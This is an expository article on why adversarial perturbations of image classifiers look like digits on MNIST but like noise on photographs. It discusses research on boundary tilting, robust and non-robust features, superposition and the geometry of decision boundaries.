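Suppose the network assigns an image of a 2 probabilities of 0.9 for 2, 0.08 for 7 and 0.02 for the other digits combined. The gradient is then 0.08 × J₇ − 0.1 × J₂, plus a small remainder. MNIST digits are white on black, so adding this gradient to the image adds ink where it supports a 7 and removes ink where it supports a 2. If J₇ looks like a 7 and J₂ looks like a 2, the perturbation erases the 2 and draws a 7, the next most probable digit.

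The explanation depends on that "if", the assumption that the Jacobian "encodes the local version of corresponding classes", as Lyu and colleagues put it. The formula doesn't establish this, because it follows from calculus alone and holds equally for networks whose perturbations look like noise. Lyu and colleagues support the assumption by pointing out that units in convolutional networks respond to patterns found in natural images. This evidence is indirect, because J₇ mixes the effects of all the units. They also accept that the assumption may not hold strictly for more complex data.

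They also use the formula to explain why only three of the ten digits changed into something else. When the network is confident, as they suppose it was for the 0, 1 and 9, the errors are small and the digit stays clear. When its confidence is low, the result is fuzzy, and when it confuses two digits, one changes cleanly into the other.

The part about confidence does not follow, because Lyu and colleagues scaled every perturbation to the same length. If the network in the example had given 0.99 to 2, 0.008 to 7 and 0.002 to the rest in the same proportions, every error would be ten times smaller, and with the same Jacobian, scaling would produce exactly the same perturbation. The clarity of the picture depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong digits. It would be clean if one wrong digit received nearly all of that probability, but might well look fuzzy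 if several shared it, because the perturbation would then be a mixture. Lyu and colleagues don't report the probabilities for their ten digits, so readers cannot check which account fits.

### What the enlarged digits show

Lyu and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations morph images into other classes "in a very minimal form", which networks detect but people miss. They think this could also explain transfer, where a perturbation computed for one model fools other models. If a perturbation is a real step towards a 7, any model that has learned what a 7 looks like should respond to it. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to the models' linear behaviour. Lyu and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible, since a linear classifier can also capture what digits look like.

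The size of the enlarged perturbations weakens this conclusion. A typical digit has a length of about 9.4, so a perturbation of length 10 is longer than the digit. Two typical digits are 9.4 × √2 ≈ 13.3 apart if they have no ink in common, and 10 apart if they share about 43% of their ink. A perturbation of this length could therefore replace many digits with a different digit.

The size of a perturbation alone would not turn a 2 into a 7, though. Random noise of similar strength covers a digit in speckle, and the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested still classified most such digits correctly. So the direction of the gradient probably carried some information about digits, at least for the 2, the 3 and the 6. But Lyu and colleagues show no random perturbation of length 10 for comparison, and they judged for themselves which digits the perturbed images show. A viewer who already knows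 which digits a network tends to confuse may see a 5 where somebody else sees a damaged 6.

The inference from length 10 to length 1 is also doubtful, because at length 1 the 2 has undergone only a tenth of the change and people still see a 2. Lyu and colleagues also do not report how the network classified the ten digits. In other experiments, it typically took perturbations of length 1.1 to 1.4 to make standard MNIST networks misclassify a digit, so the network may still have classified some of the ten correctly. The pictures are therefore evidence that some perturbations point towards another digit, but not that a perturbation too small to notice changes the digit's class.

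### The same digits with a different classifier

In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, Tanay shows how much the picture of a perturbation can change when the digits stay the same. The example is a classifier that separates 2s from 3s. Because the classifier is linear, a picture of its worst-case L2 perturbation is also a picture of its weights.

Tanay varied only the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from fitting the quirks of individual training images. The perturbation is barely visible and hard to interpret when regularisation is weak, but under strong regularisation it is clearly visible as the difference between the average 2 and the average 3.

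Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain this with a short formula. Let i and j be the average images of two classes of equal size, and let θ be the angle between the classifier's weights and the difference j − i. The average distance of the training images from the boundary between the classes is then

½ × ‖j − i‖ × cos θ

where ‖j − i‖ is the L2 distance between the averages, and images on the wrong side of the boundary count as negative. To see why, measure all distances along the direction of the weights. The average distance for one class is the distance of its average image from the boundary. The distances of the two average images add up to the part of j − i that lies along the weights, and half of that sum is the average over both classes.

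When θ is 0, the weights point from one average to the other, and the images are as far from the boundary as a linear classifier can place them. As θ approaches 90°, this distance shrinks towards zero, and tiny perturbations can push the images across the boundary. Tanay and Griffin call this tilting. A tilted boundary can still separate the classes because it relies on faint combinations of pixels that hardly vary between images. A weakly regularised classifier uses these combinations to classify the last few difficult training images correctly.

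The numbers come from an earlier experiment in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), which trained the classifier on 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The angle was about 4° at the strongest level and 83° at the weakest. By the formula, this increase cuts the average distance to about an eighth. As regularisation weakened, the weights looked first like the difference between the class averages, then like other smooth patterns, and finally like random noise. The classifier made the fewest errors on new digits at an intermediate level, so the version with the most readable perturbation was not the most accurate.

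Tanay and Griffin show the same effect on an artificial dataset. Each image has 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, and its worst-case perturbation turns a black right half grey and then white, which changes the image's true class. They then replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise. With regularisation, the perturbation hardly changed. Without it, the classifier fitted even the corrupted images, and its perturbation became a barely visible speckle.

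Regularisation doesn't help if it acts on a rescaled version of the pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variability before training on 3s and 7s, the error rate fell slightly, to 1.2%, but the angle rose to about 86°. A few pixels near the edge of the image dominated the weights, so the perturbation could change the classifier's answer without altering the digit.

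Tanay and Griffin also dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that people would not readily connect the classic perturbation for 3s and 7s with the difference between the two digits. They compared the perturbation with the average 3 minus the average 7, saw a resemblance and called the perturbation interpretable. Both views are reasonable, since a person may recognise the pattern only after seeing the averages.

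A readable perturbation of this kind does not necessarily change what a digit shows. Every 2 receives the same blurred pattern, wherever its strokes are. Tanay and Griffin say that such perturbations do not match the true features that distinguish the classes, and that people can interpret them only as the best features available to a linear model. Their classifier for 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of the test digits only when the perturbation reached length 4.6, about half the length of a typical digit.

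Regularisation had a similar effect on LeNet, a small convolutional network with curved boundaries and a different gradient for each image. Tanay and Griffin trained one copy with weak weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, and another with weight decay a thousand times stronger. They then perturbed each digit until the network classified it as the next digit up, for example a 0 as a 1. The strongly regularised copy needed larger perturbations, which Tanay and Griffin judged more meaningful to people. It also had a lower test error, 1.2% against 1.6%. In their experience, the benefit of regularisation fades as models become more non-linear.

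The same handwritten 2 can have a readable perturbation for one classifier and an unreadable one for another, even if both classify ordinary digits well. A picture of a perturbation is therefore evidence about a particular model, and readers should not treat it as a property of the digit.

### A robust network with unreadable perturbations

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea of tilting to deep networks. It proposes that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that a worst-case perturbation moves an image towards other realistic images. If so, people should be able to interpret perturbations computed against a robust digit network.

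In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues examined the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the most successful defence. They applied many attacks to each digit and kept the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the network's classification. These perturbations were clearly visible but made little sense to people.

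One reason may be that the network was robust only in the norm used in its training. Mądry and colleagues had trained it with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The median L2 perturbation that fooled it was 1.4 long, compared with 1.1 for a standard network. Changing 4 pixels was typically enough to fool it, whereas fooling the standard network took 9. Training in one norm could leave a boundary tilted in directions that only another norm allows, so the result does not refute the proposal about tilting.

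Schott and colleagues also trained a standard network on digits whose pixels they had rounded to 0 or 1. Its median L∞ perturbation was 0.34, the same as for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, even though the standard network had learned nothing new about strokes. Rounding works because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white.

The size of the perturbations depends heavily on the attack. On the robust network, DeepFool, which follows gradients, found perturbations with a median L2 length of 9.0, nearly the length of a digit. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, found perturbations of length 1.4. Someone who plotted only the DeepFool perturbations would see changes large enough to redraw a digit and might conclude that nothing smaller could fool the network.

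### A classifier that draws digits

Schott and colleagues built an alternative called analysis by synthesis, or ABS. It contains ten generative models, one for each digit. A generative model learns to produce new images like those in its training set, and here each one saw examples of only a single digit. It turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a drawing of that digit, and different codes give different handwriting. To classify an image, ABS works as follows:

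1. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes and keep the one that fits the image best.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent, so that the drawing matches the image as closely as possible.
3. Score the digit by how well its best drawing matches the image, and subtract a penalty if the code is an unusual one.
4. Choose the digit with the highest score.

If Gₖ is the best drawing of digit k, the score is, up to a constant,

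scoreₖ = −‖x − Gₖ‖² / (2σ²) − penalty

where σ is a fixed number that sets how much mismatched pixels count. Because the score depends on the squared distance between the image and the drawing, it changes only gradually as the image changes. This allowed Schott and colleagues to calculate a size below which no L2 perturbation can alter the answer for a given image. The average of these guaranteed sizes was 0.69, provided that the search really finds the best drawing.

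The formula also suggests why the perturbations should be readable. If the image is a 2 and its closest rival is 7, expanding the squares gives

score₇ − score₂ = x · (G₇ − G₂) / σ² + terms that do not depend directly on x

The dot means multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding the results. The most efficient small change is therefore along G₇ − G₂, the drawing of the 7 minus the drawing of the 2. It adds ink where only the 7 has strokes and removes it where only the 2 does. Lyu and colleagues had to assume that their network's gradient contained pictures of digits, but the design of ABS guarantees it. The direction G₇ − G₂ resembles the difference between class averages in Tanay's linear classifier, except that ABS fits both drawings to the particular image.

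The table shows the median size of the smallest perturbation that changed each classifier's answer, using the best result from all the attacks.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | L2 length | L∞ size | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| The same type of network with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training image) | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
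| Mądry and colleagues' robust network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

Fooling ABS required the largest L2 perturbations, about twice the size of those for the standard network. Schott and colleagues report that most of the perturbed images lay close to the perceptual boundary, where a digit could pass for either of two classes. The smallest successful perturbation can't be expected to move an image further than that. An ambiguous image halfway between a 4 and a 9 would count as a success for ABS, even though people may still give it its original label.

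Size does not fully explain why some perturbations are more readable than others. The nearest-neighbour classifier's perturbations were almost the same length as those of Mądry and colleagues' robust network, yet some produced a blend of two digits. ABS with rounded pixels had even shorter L2 perturbations than that network, and Schott and colleagues still found them meaningful. Comparing an image with whole digits seems to make a classifier's perturbations readable.

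However, Schott and colleagues judged ABS's perturbations meaningful from their own inspection of the images. One of their attacks also works by repeatedly mixing in a little of the best drawing of a rival digit, so its results would look like a blend of two digits whatever the classifier had learned. Other attacks found smaller perturbations for many images, which limits this problem. But the guaranteed average of 0.69 is well below the median of 2.3, so there may be even smaller perturbations that no attack found, and those might be less readable. ABS is also hard to extend beyond digits. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of ordinary test images correctly.

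### What is special about digits

In MNIST, every digit is centred and about the same size, so the strokes of different 3s fall in roughly the same place and their average is a blurred but recognisable 3. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, measured how much information such averages contain by assigning each test image to the class whose average overlapped with it most. This was correct for 63.1% of MNIST digits but only 28.69% of CIFAR-10 photographs, when guessing would be correct for 10% of either. Objects in photographs can appear in different places and at different angles, so averaging destroys more of their shape. A classifier that has learned little more than class averages can therefore have readable perturbations on digits, but would be less likely to have them on photographs.

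Borji and Lin found a similar contrast with random noise. They fed a million images of pure noise to a convolutional network trained on MNIST and averaged the images that the network assigned to the same digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When they repeated this with a CIFAR-10 network, the averages did not look like the objects, possibly because the photographs are less well aligned.

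Readable averages were not necessarily more useful for classification. The noise averages from a logistic regression model on MNIST did not look like digits, but matching test digits to them gave the right answer 47.6% of the time. Matching to the readable averages from the convolutional network was correct only 25.8% of the time.

Digit classes are also only a few strokes apart. Closing the left side of a 3 makes an 8, and a 20-pixel stroke has an L2 length of only about 4.5. No comparably small edit turns a photograph of a dog into one of a ship. Most pixels in a digit image are also close to black or white already, so any large change has to add or remove ink. Pixels in a photograph can usually get either lighter or darker, which allows for fine texture that doesn't resemble a stroke.

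The small number of pixels in MNIST digits probably matters less than it seems. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, about 50 times as many, and added a little random noise. A linear classifier trained on the larger images had the same 2.7% error rate and very similar-looking weights. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool it grew only roughly in proportion to image width, and the perturbation was no less visible. Enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding new kinds of detail, whereas photographs have more pixels and also far more ways to vary.

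Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far 500 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs are from the nearest decision boundary. For each test image, they searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed the network's answer. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to all the previous ones. They tested a standard and an adversarially trained network on each dataset.

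Along the nearest direction, a perturbation of length 0.1 cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 51%, and one of length 0.5 cut it to zero. The standard MNIST network still had 1.77% accuracy at length 2. At that length, the adversarially trained networks kept 68.99% accuracy on MNIST and 2.72% on CIFAR-10. A length of 0.1 is about 0.3% of the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Schott and colleagues found a median perturbation length of 1.1 for a standard MNIST network, which is about 12% of the length of a typical digit image. A perturbation that fools a digit classifier is therefore much larger relative to the image, so it is more likely to be visible as a change in the strokes.

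Digits also have fewer directions in which a small perturbation changes the network's classification. In the fifth direction that Paiton and colleagues found, the standard MNIST network still had 83.54% accuracy at a perturbation length of 2. The standard CIFAR-10 network had zero accuracy at length 0.5, even in the tenth direction. They found at least 50 such directions for every CIFAR-10 image but fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the digits. Because so many unrelated perturbations can fool a network on a photograph, there is little reason to expect any one of them to look like the new class.

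Part of this difference comes from the limits on pixel values. Paiton and colleagues say directions are hard to find for MNIST because its images lie very close to those limits. When they randomly combined the first six directions for the standard MNIST network, the boundary was outside the valid range about 90% of the time. Many perturbations that would change the network's answer would need pixels darker than black or brighter than white, so no attack can use them on a real image.

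## Why perturbations of natural images look like noise

A perturbation that fools a standard photograph classifier is usually too faint to see, and when magnified it tends to look like coloured speckle. This is partly because a photograph has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the classifier's output.

### Many tiny changes

Suppose a linear classifier computes its score from an image of d numbers, and every weight is either 1/√d or −1/√d, so that the weight vector has length 1. As in the four-pixel example, the worst-case L∞ perturbation shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. If a coin toss decides whether each number rises or falls by ε, most of the effects on the score cancel, and it typically shifts by only about ε.

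The worst-case perturbation is therefore about √d times as effective as random noise of the same size. That ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 shifts the score by about 6.1, which can change the answer without adding a visible stroke to the photograph. The same shift on an MNIST digit takes a change of 0.22 per pixel, which turns the black background visibly grey.

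The shift in score needed to change the answer depends on the classifier. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, the nearest image that a linear classifier with random weights would classify differently is about ‖x‖/√d away, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the image and d is its number of pixel values. That distance is 3.6% of the length of a digit image but only 0.26% of the length of an ImageNet photograph. The paper proves that convolutional networks with random weights also have adversarial perturbations of this order, and that a single gradient step finds one with a probability of at least 95%. The proof covers networks with two classes, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and does not address how training changes the weights.

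Training seems to matter a lot. The estimate is about 0.5 for photographs and 0.34 for digits. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on trained networks needed perturbations with average lengths of 0.32 on ImageNet and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, both smaller than the estimate, but 1.36 on MNIST, four times the estimate for digits.

The number of pixels explains why a perturbation can be faint, but not why it looks like noise. If every weight in the linear classifier were positive, the worst-case perturbation would darken the whole picture evenly. If the weights formed an outline of a dog, so would the perturbation. It looks like speckle only if the weights change sign haphazardly from one pixel to the next. Tanay and Griffin's perturbations were also no less visible on enlarged digits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add that the number of pixels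 cannot be the full explanation, because researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the same photographs. We still need to explain why a classifier would learn weights that look like speckle.

### Pooling weak evidence

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give one answer with a simple mathematical model. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals the class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly above zero for class +1 and equally far below zero for class −1.

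Let d be 10,000 and the centres 0.03 and −0.03. A single weak feature then has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01 but leaves the centres at 0.03 and −0.03. Each centre is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on this average, because the strong feature is right only 95% of the time.

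An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature of an example of class +1, which moves their centre from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of class −1, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. Each weak feature has changed by only 6% of its natural standard deviation. The strong feature can move only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

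Could a cleverer classifier be both accurate and robust? Tsipras and colleagues prove that it could not. If a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary examples, its accuracy under this attack is at most 19δ. The 19 comes from counting the examples in which the strong and weak features point to different classes:

- Among ordinary examples, 5% have this conflict, and the weak features are then the ones to trust. A classifier with total error δ can be wrong on at most δ/0.05 of the conflicting examples.
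- Under attack, 95% of examples have the conflict, and now the strong feature is the one to trust. The classifier cannot distinguish these from the ordinary conflicting examples, so it gets them right only where it used to be wrong.

This gives a limit of 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ. The remaining 5% of attacked examples do not raise it. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise the limit, because it follows from the data's distribution.

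In this version of the model, all the weak features are correlated with the class in the same direction, so the perturbation would be a uniform shift. But the mathematics stays the same if we reverse the sign of any of the features. If we reverse a random half of them and lay the features out as pixels, the perturbation becomes an irregular pattern of +0.06 and −0.06. A viewer could not distinguish it from a pattern made by tossing a coin, even though every pixel in it is evidence for a class. A coin-toss pattern would shift the classifier's average by only about 0.0006, a hundredth as much as the perturbation does.

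The model also suggests why perturbations transfer. Two classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data will rely on the same weak features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with linear classifiers. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the class, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the class fell below a threshold. When they trained a standard classifier on only the most informative pixels, it became robust without adversarial training. Adding the weaker pixels back raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. But the mathematical model assumes thousands of independent weak clues, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so experiments are needed to determine whether photographs contain enough such clues.

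### Training on labels that match only the perturbation

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct class on ordinary images. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives a worst-case perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if the perturbation can reverse it. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature and the average of the weak features are both useful, but only the strong feature is robust.

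Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 ran as follows:

1. Train a standard model on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In one version, the target was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so that every cat got the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
3. Use projected gradient descent to perturb the image until the model classifies it as the target, with an L2 budget of 0.5. That is less than 2% of a typical image's length, so people still see the original object.
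4. Replace the image's label with the target.
5. Train a new model from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new model on ordinary, unperturbed photographs with their correct labels.

To people, the new training set looks mislabelled. In the second version, every picture of a cat has the label "deer", so a model that learned from the visible cats would call an ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero.

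Instead, the new model classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The figure was 63.3% with random targets and 95.3% with ordinary training. Random targets could occasionally match the true class, but far too rarely to explain the 63.3%. The models trained with fixed and random targets did about as well on a newer collection of similar photographs, scoring 44% and 55% respectively, so they had not merely fitted peculiarities of the test set. The experiment also worked on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, where the accuracies were 64.4% and 87.9% respectively.

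In the fixed-target training set, only the perturbations linked the images to their new labels in a helpful way, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. When a perturbation pushes a picture of a cat towards "deer", it adds something that real pictures of deer tend to have, even though people see it as noise and would not recognise it as part of a deer.

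This makes a noisy-looking difference image poor evidence that the perturbation has nothing to do with the target class. The picture still shows a cat rather than a deer, since the human label is still "cat" and most of what makes it a cat is still there. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, suggests that people may miss features of the target class because our eyesight is less acute, or because we cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. Both suggestions are plausible, but the relabelling experiment tests neither, because it involved no human viewers.

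As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed-target version with perturbations computed against a robust model. These perturbations seldom change the robust model's prediction, so they should contain little useful signal about the target. A model trained on the resulting images classified only 5.8% of ordinary photographs correctly. It gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, labelling cats as deer, for example, as in its training data.

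They also tried removing the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until a robust model's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training image. Standard training on these altered images produced a model with 85.4% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a model trained on the ordinary images. The training procedure was the same for both models, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

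### Perturbations that teach nothing

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses published soon after the paper, Goh (2019) questioned the version with random targets. Random target labels have no correlation with the visible objects, so even a slight push towards the target's visible features creates a correlation that a new model can learn. Goh trained a simple linear model on these images using only ten features known to be robust, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Some of the 63.3% accuracy may therefore come from faint versions of ordinary features. With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so such features are less likely to explain the 43.7% accuracy.

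The main objection came from Nakkiran (2019), who accepted the result in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* but argued that many other perturbations contain no useful features. To make such perturbations, Nakkiran attacked one network while keeping ten others correct. Each step lowered the first network's loss for the target class and the other ten networks' average loss for the true class. Any pattern that all the networks associate with the target should then cancel out, leaving only patterns specific to the first network.

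These perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time under an L∞ budget of 8/255, but fooled a newly trained network into giving the same answer only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary projected gradient descent, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The table shows how often the newly trained models gave the correct label for ordinary photographs and how often they gave the next label in the list.

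| Perturbations in the training images | Correct label | Next label in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard model, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust model, L2 budget 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
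| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new models ignored the non-transferring perturbations and learned from the visible objects, presumably because the perturbations contained nothing useful.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black or all white apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. After a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after its first pass through the data and became fragile only as it fitted the wrong labels. When Tanay and Griffin replaced some training images with noise, their linear classifier behaved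 similarly.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had claimed that some adversarial perturbations use real features, not that all do. Because some do, they argued, fixing the flaws in a model will not remove its vulnerability. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations that did not transfer were the same ones that a new model learned nothing from. In their original experiments, the original perturbations most often fooled the kinds of network that learned best from the relabelled images.

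Another respondent, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new model might be copying the old one through its perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this is close to their own view. The new model was useful on real photographs, which it would not have been if the features it copied were useless there.

The reply convincingly defends the original claim, though Nakkiran's results convincingly show that the claim has limits. Both kinds of perturbation exist, and nothing suggests that people could tell them apart by looking at a difference image. A better test is to try the perturbation on a separately trained network. If that network gives the same wrong answer, the perturbation probably contains something that models in general associate with the target class.

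### Features that interfere

A more recent explanation is based on how a network represents images internally. Each layer represents an image as a fixed list of numbers, say 512 of them. Researchers often think of each property that the network detects, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of those numbers. At most 512 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but a network can represent far more properties if their directions overlap a little. This arrangement is known as superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one property also partly activates others. An ordinary image activates few properties, so this interference is usually small, but an attacker can activate many at once.

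A small example shows how this creates a weakness. A network has to pick the largest of four numbers, but it can store only two numbers internally. It stores the first minus the third, and the second minus the fourth. It then picks the larger number from the pair whose difference is further from zero. This works well when most of the four numbers are near zero.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | First − third | Second − fourth | Answer |
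|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | First |
| After changes of 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.39 | Second |

The first number is still the largest after the perturbation, so the network's new answer is wrong. Half of the shift came from the third and fourth numbers, which don't affect whether the first is larger than the second. If the network had kept all four numbers, changes of 0.02 would not have changed its answer.

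Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a larger version of this task. Their networks had to find the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer numbers than there were classes. The researchers could recompute the true class after every perturbation, which nobody can do for photographs. They calculated which perturbation should work best from the overlaps between the directions. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction. Random perturbations had a similarity of about 0.

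When the layer had room for every class, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. The only way to change the network's answer was to change the true class as well. In this task, then, interference made adversarial examples possible.

Stevinson and colleagues also used the task to measure how often perturbations transfer between networks trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their directions differently, and 5% of perturbations transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

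For photographs, the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects. One perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer held two numbers, but only 0.16 when it held ten, one for each class. The two-number network classified only 58.7% of unperturbed images correctly. Interference at the output therefore explains little about the ten-number network, although interference in earlier layers may still matter. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

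Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their explanation, perturbations look noisy because an attack works through many features at once, which are unrelated except that their directions overlap with the target's. Small amounts of fur, wheel and many other features would look like noise when added together.

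Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For real images, they examined ImageNet networks of varying robustness with sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. But this measure is indirect, and they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness would change too.

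In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave a network of the same small type 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while a standard network kept all 100 features at two of those levels. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to fit in, so interference falls.

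The link is appealing, but the experiment's design made it rather easy to find. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so failing to reconstruct a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as failing to reconstruct a strong one. The network also had no classes to predict, so a weak feature could not be useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. As Elimadi says, the idea still needs to be tested on real networks.

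### Images that a network confidently accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network would confidently assign to a class. Most of these images are not photographs of anything. To sample the set for the class "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in.

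Their main measure is the participation ratio. If a collection of images varies equally in k directions and not at all in the others, its participation ratio is k. With variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the main directions, the formula is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class had a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. Real photographs of a class had a ratio of about 10, or about 20 by a second method. For a standard ImageNet network, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a maximum of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most of the sampled images look like noise to people.

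If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any image will be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified region of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The squared distance from a random image to the region includes a term of (D − d)/6, one sixth for each direction in which the region does not extend. For CIFAR-10, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one that fills the space. This would also explain why the perturbations look like noise. Most of the "cat" region doesn't look like a cat, so a short path into it from an image of a dog need not pass through anything that does.

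However, the simplified region does not explain why the perturbations are so small. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average length of 0.17 to change a CIFAR-10 network's answer. The two lengths are not fully comparable, because 7 is the distance from random noise, but the gap is still large.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from a standard network with no robustness to some of the most robust available. As predicted, the more robust networks had confident regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions were further from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. The sampled images became recognisable only for the classes with the lowest ratios in the most robust networks. One network produced a recognisable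 horse, dog and deer, for classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another network, which was 43% accurate under attack, had ratios of 1,397 or more and produced only noise.

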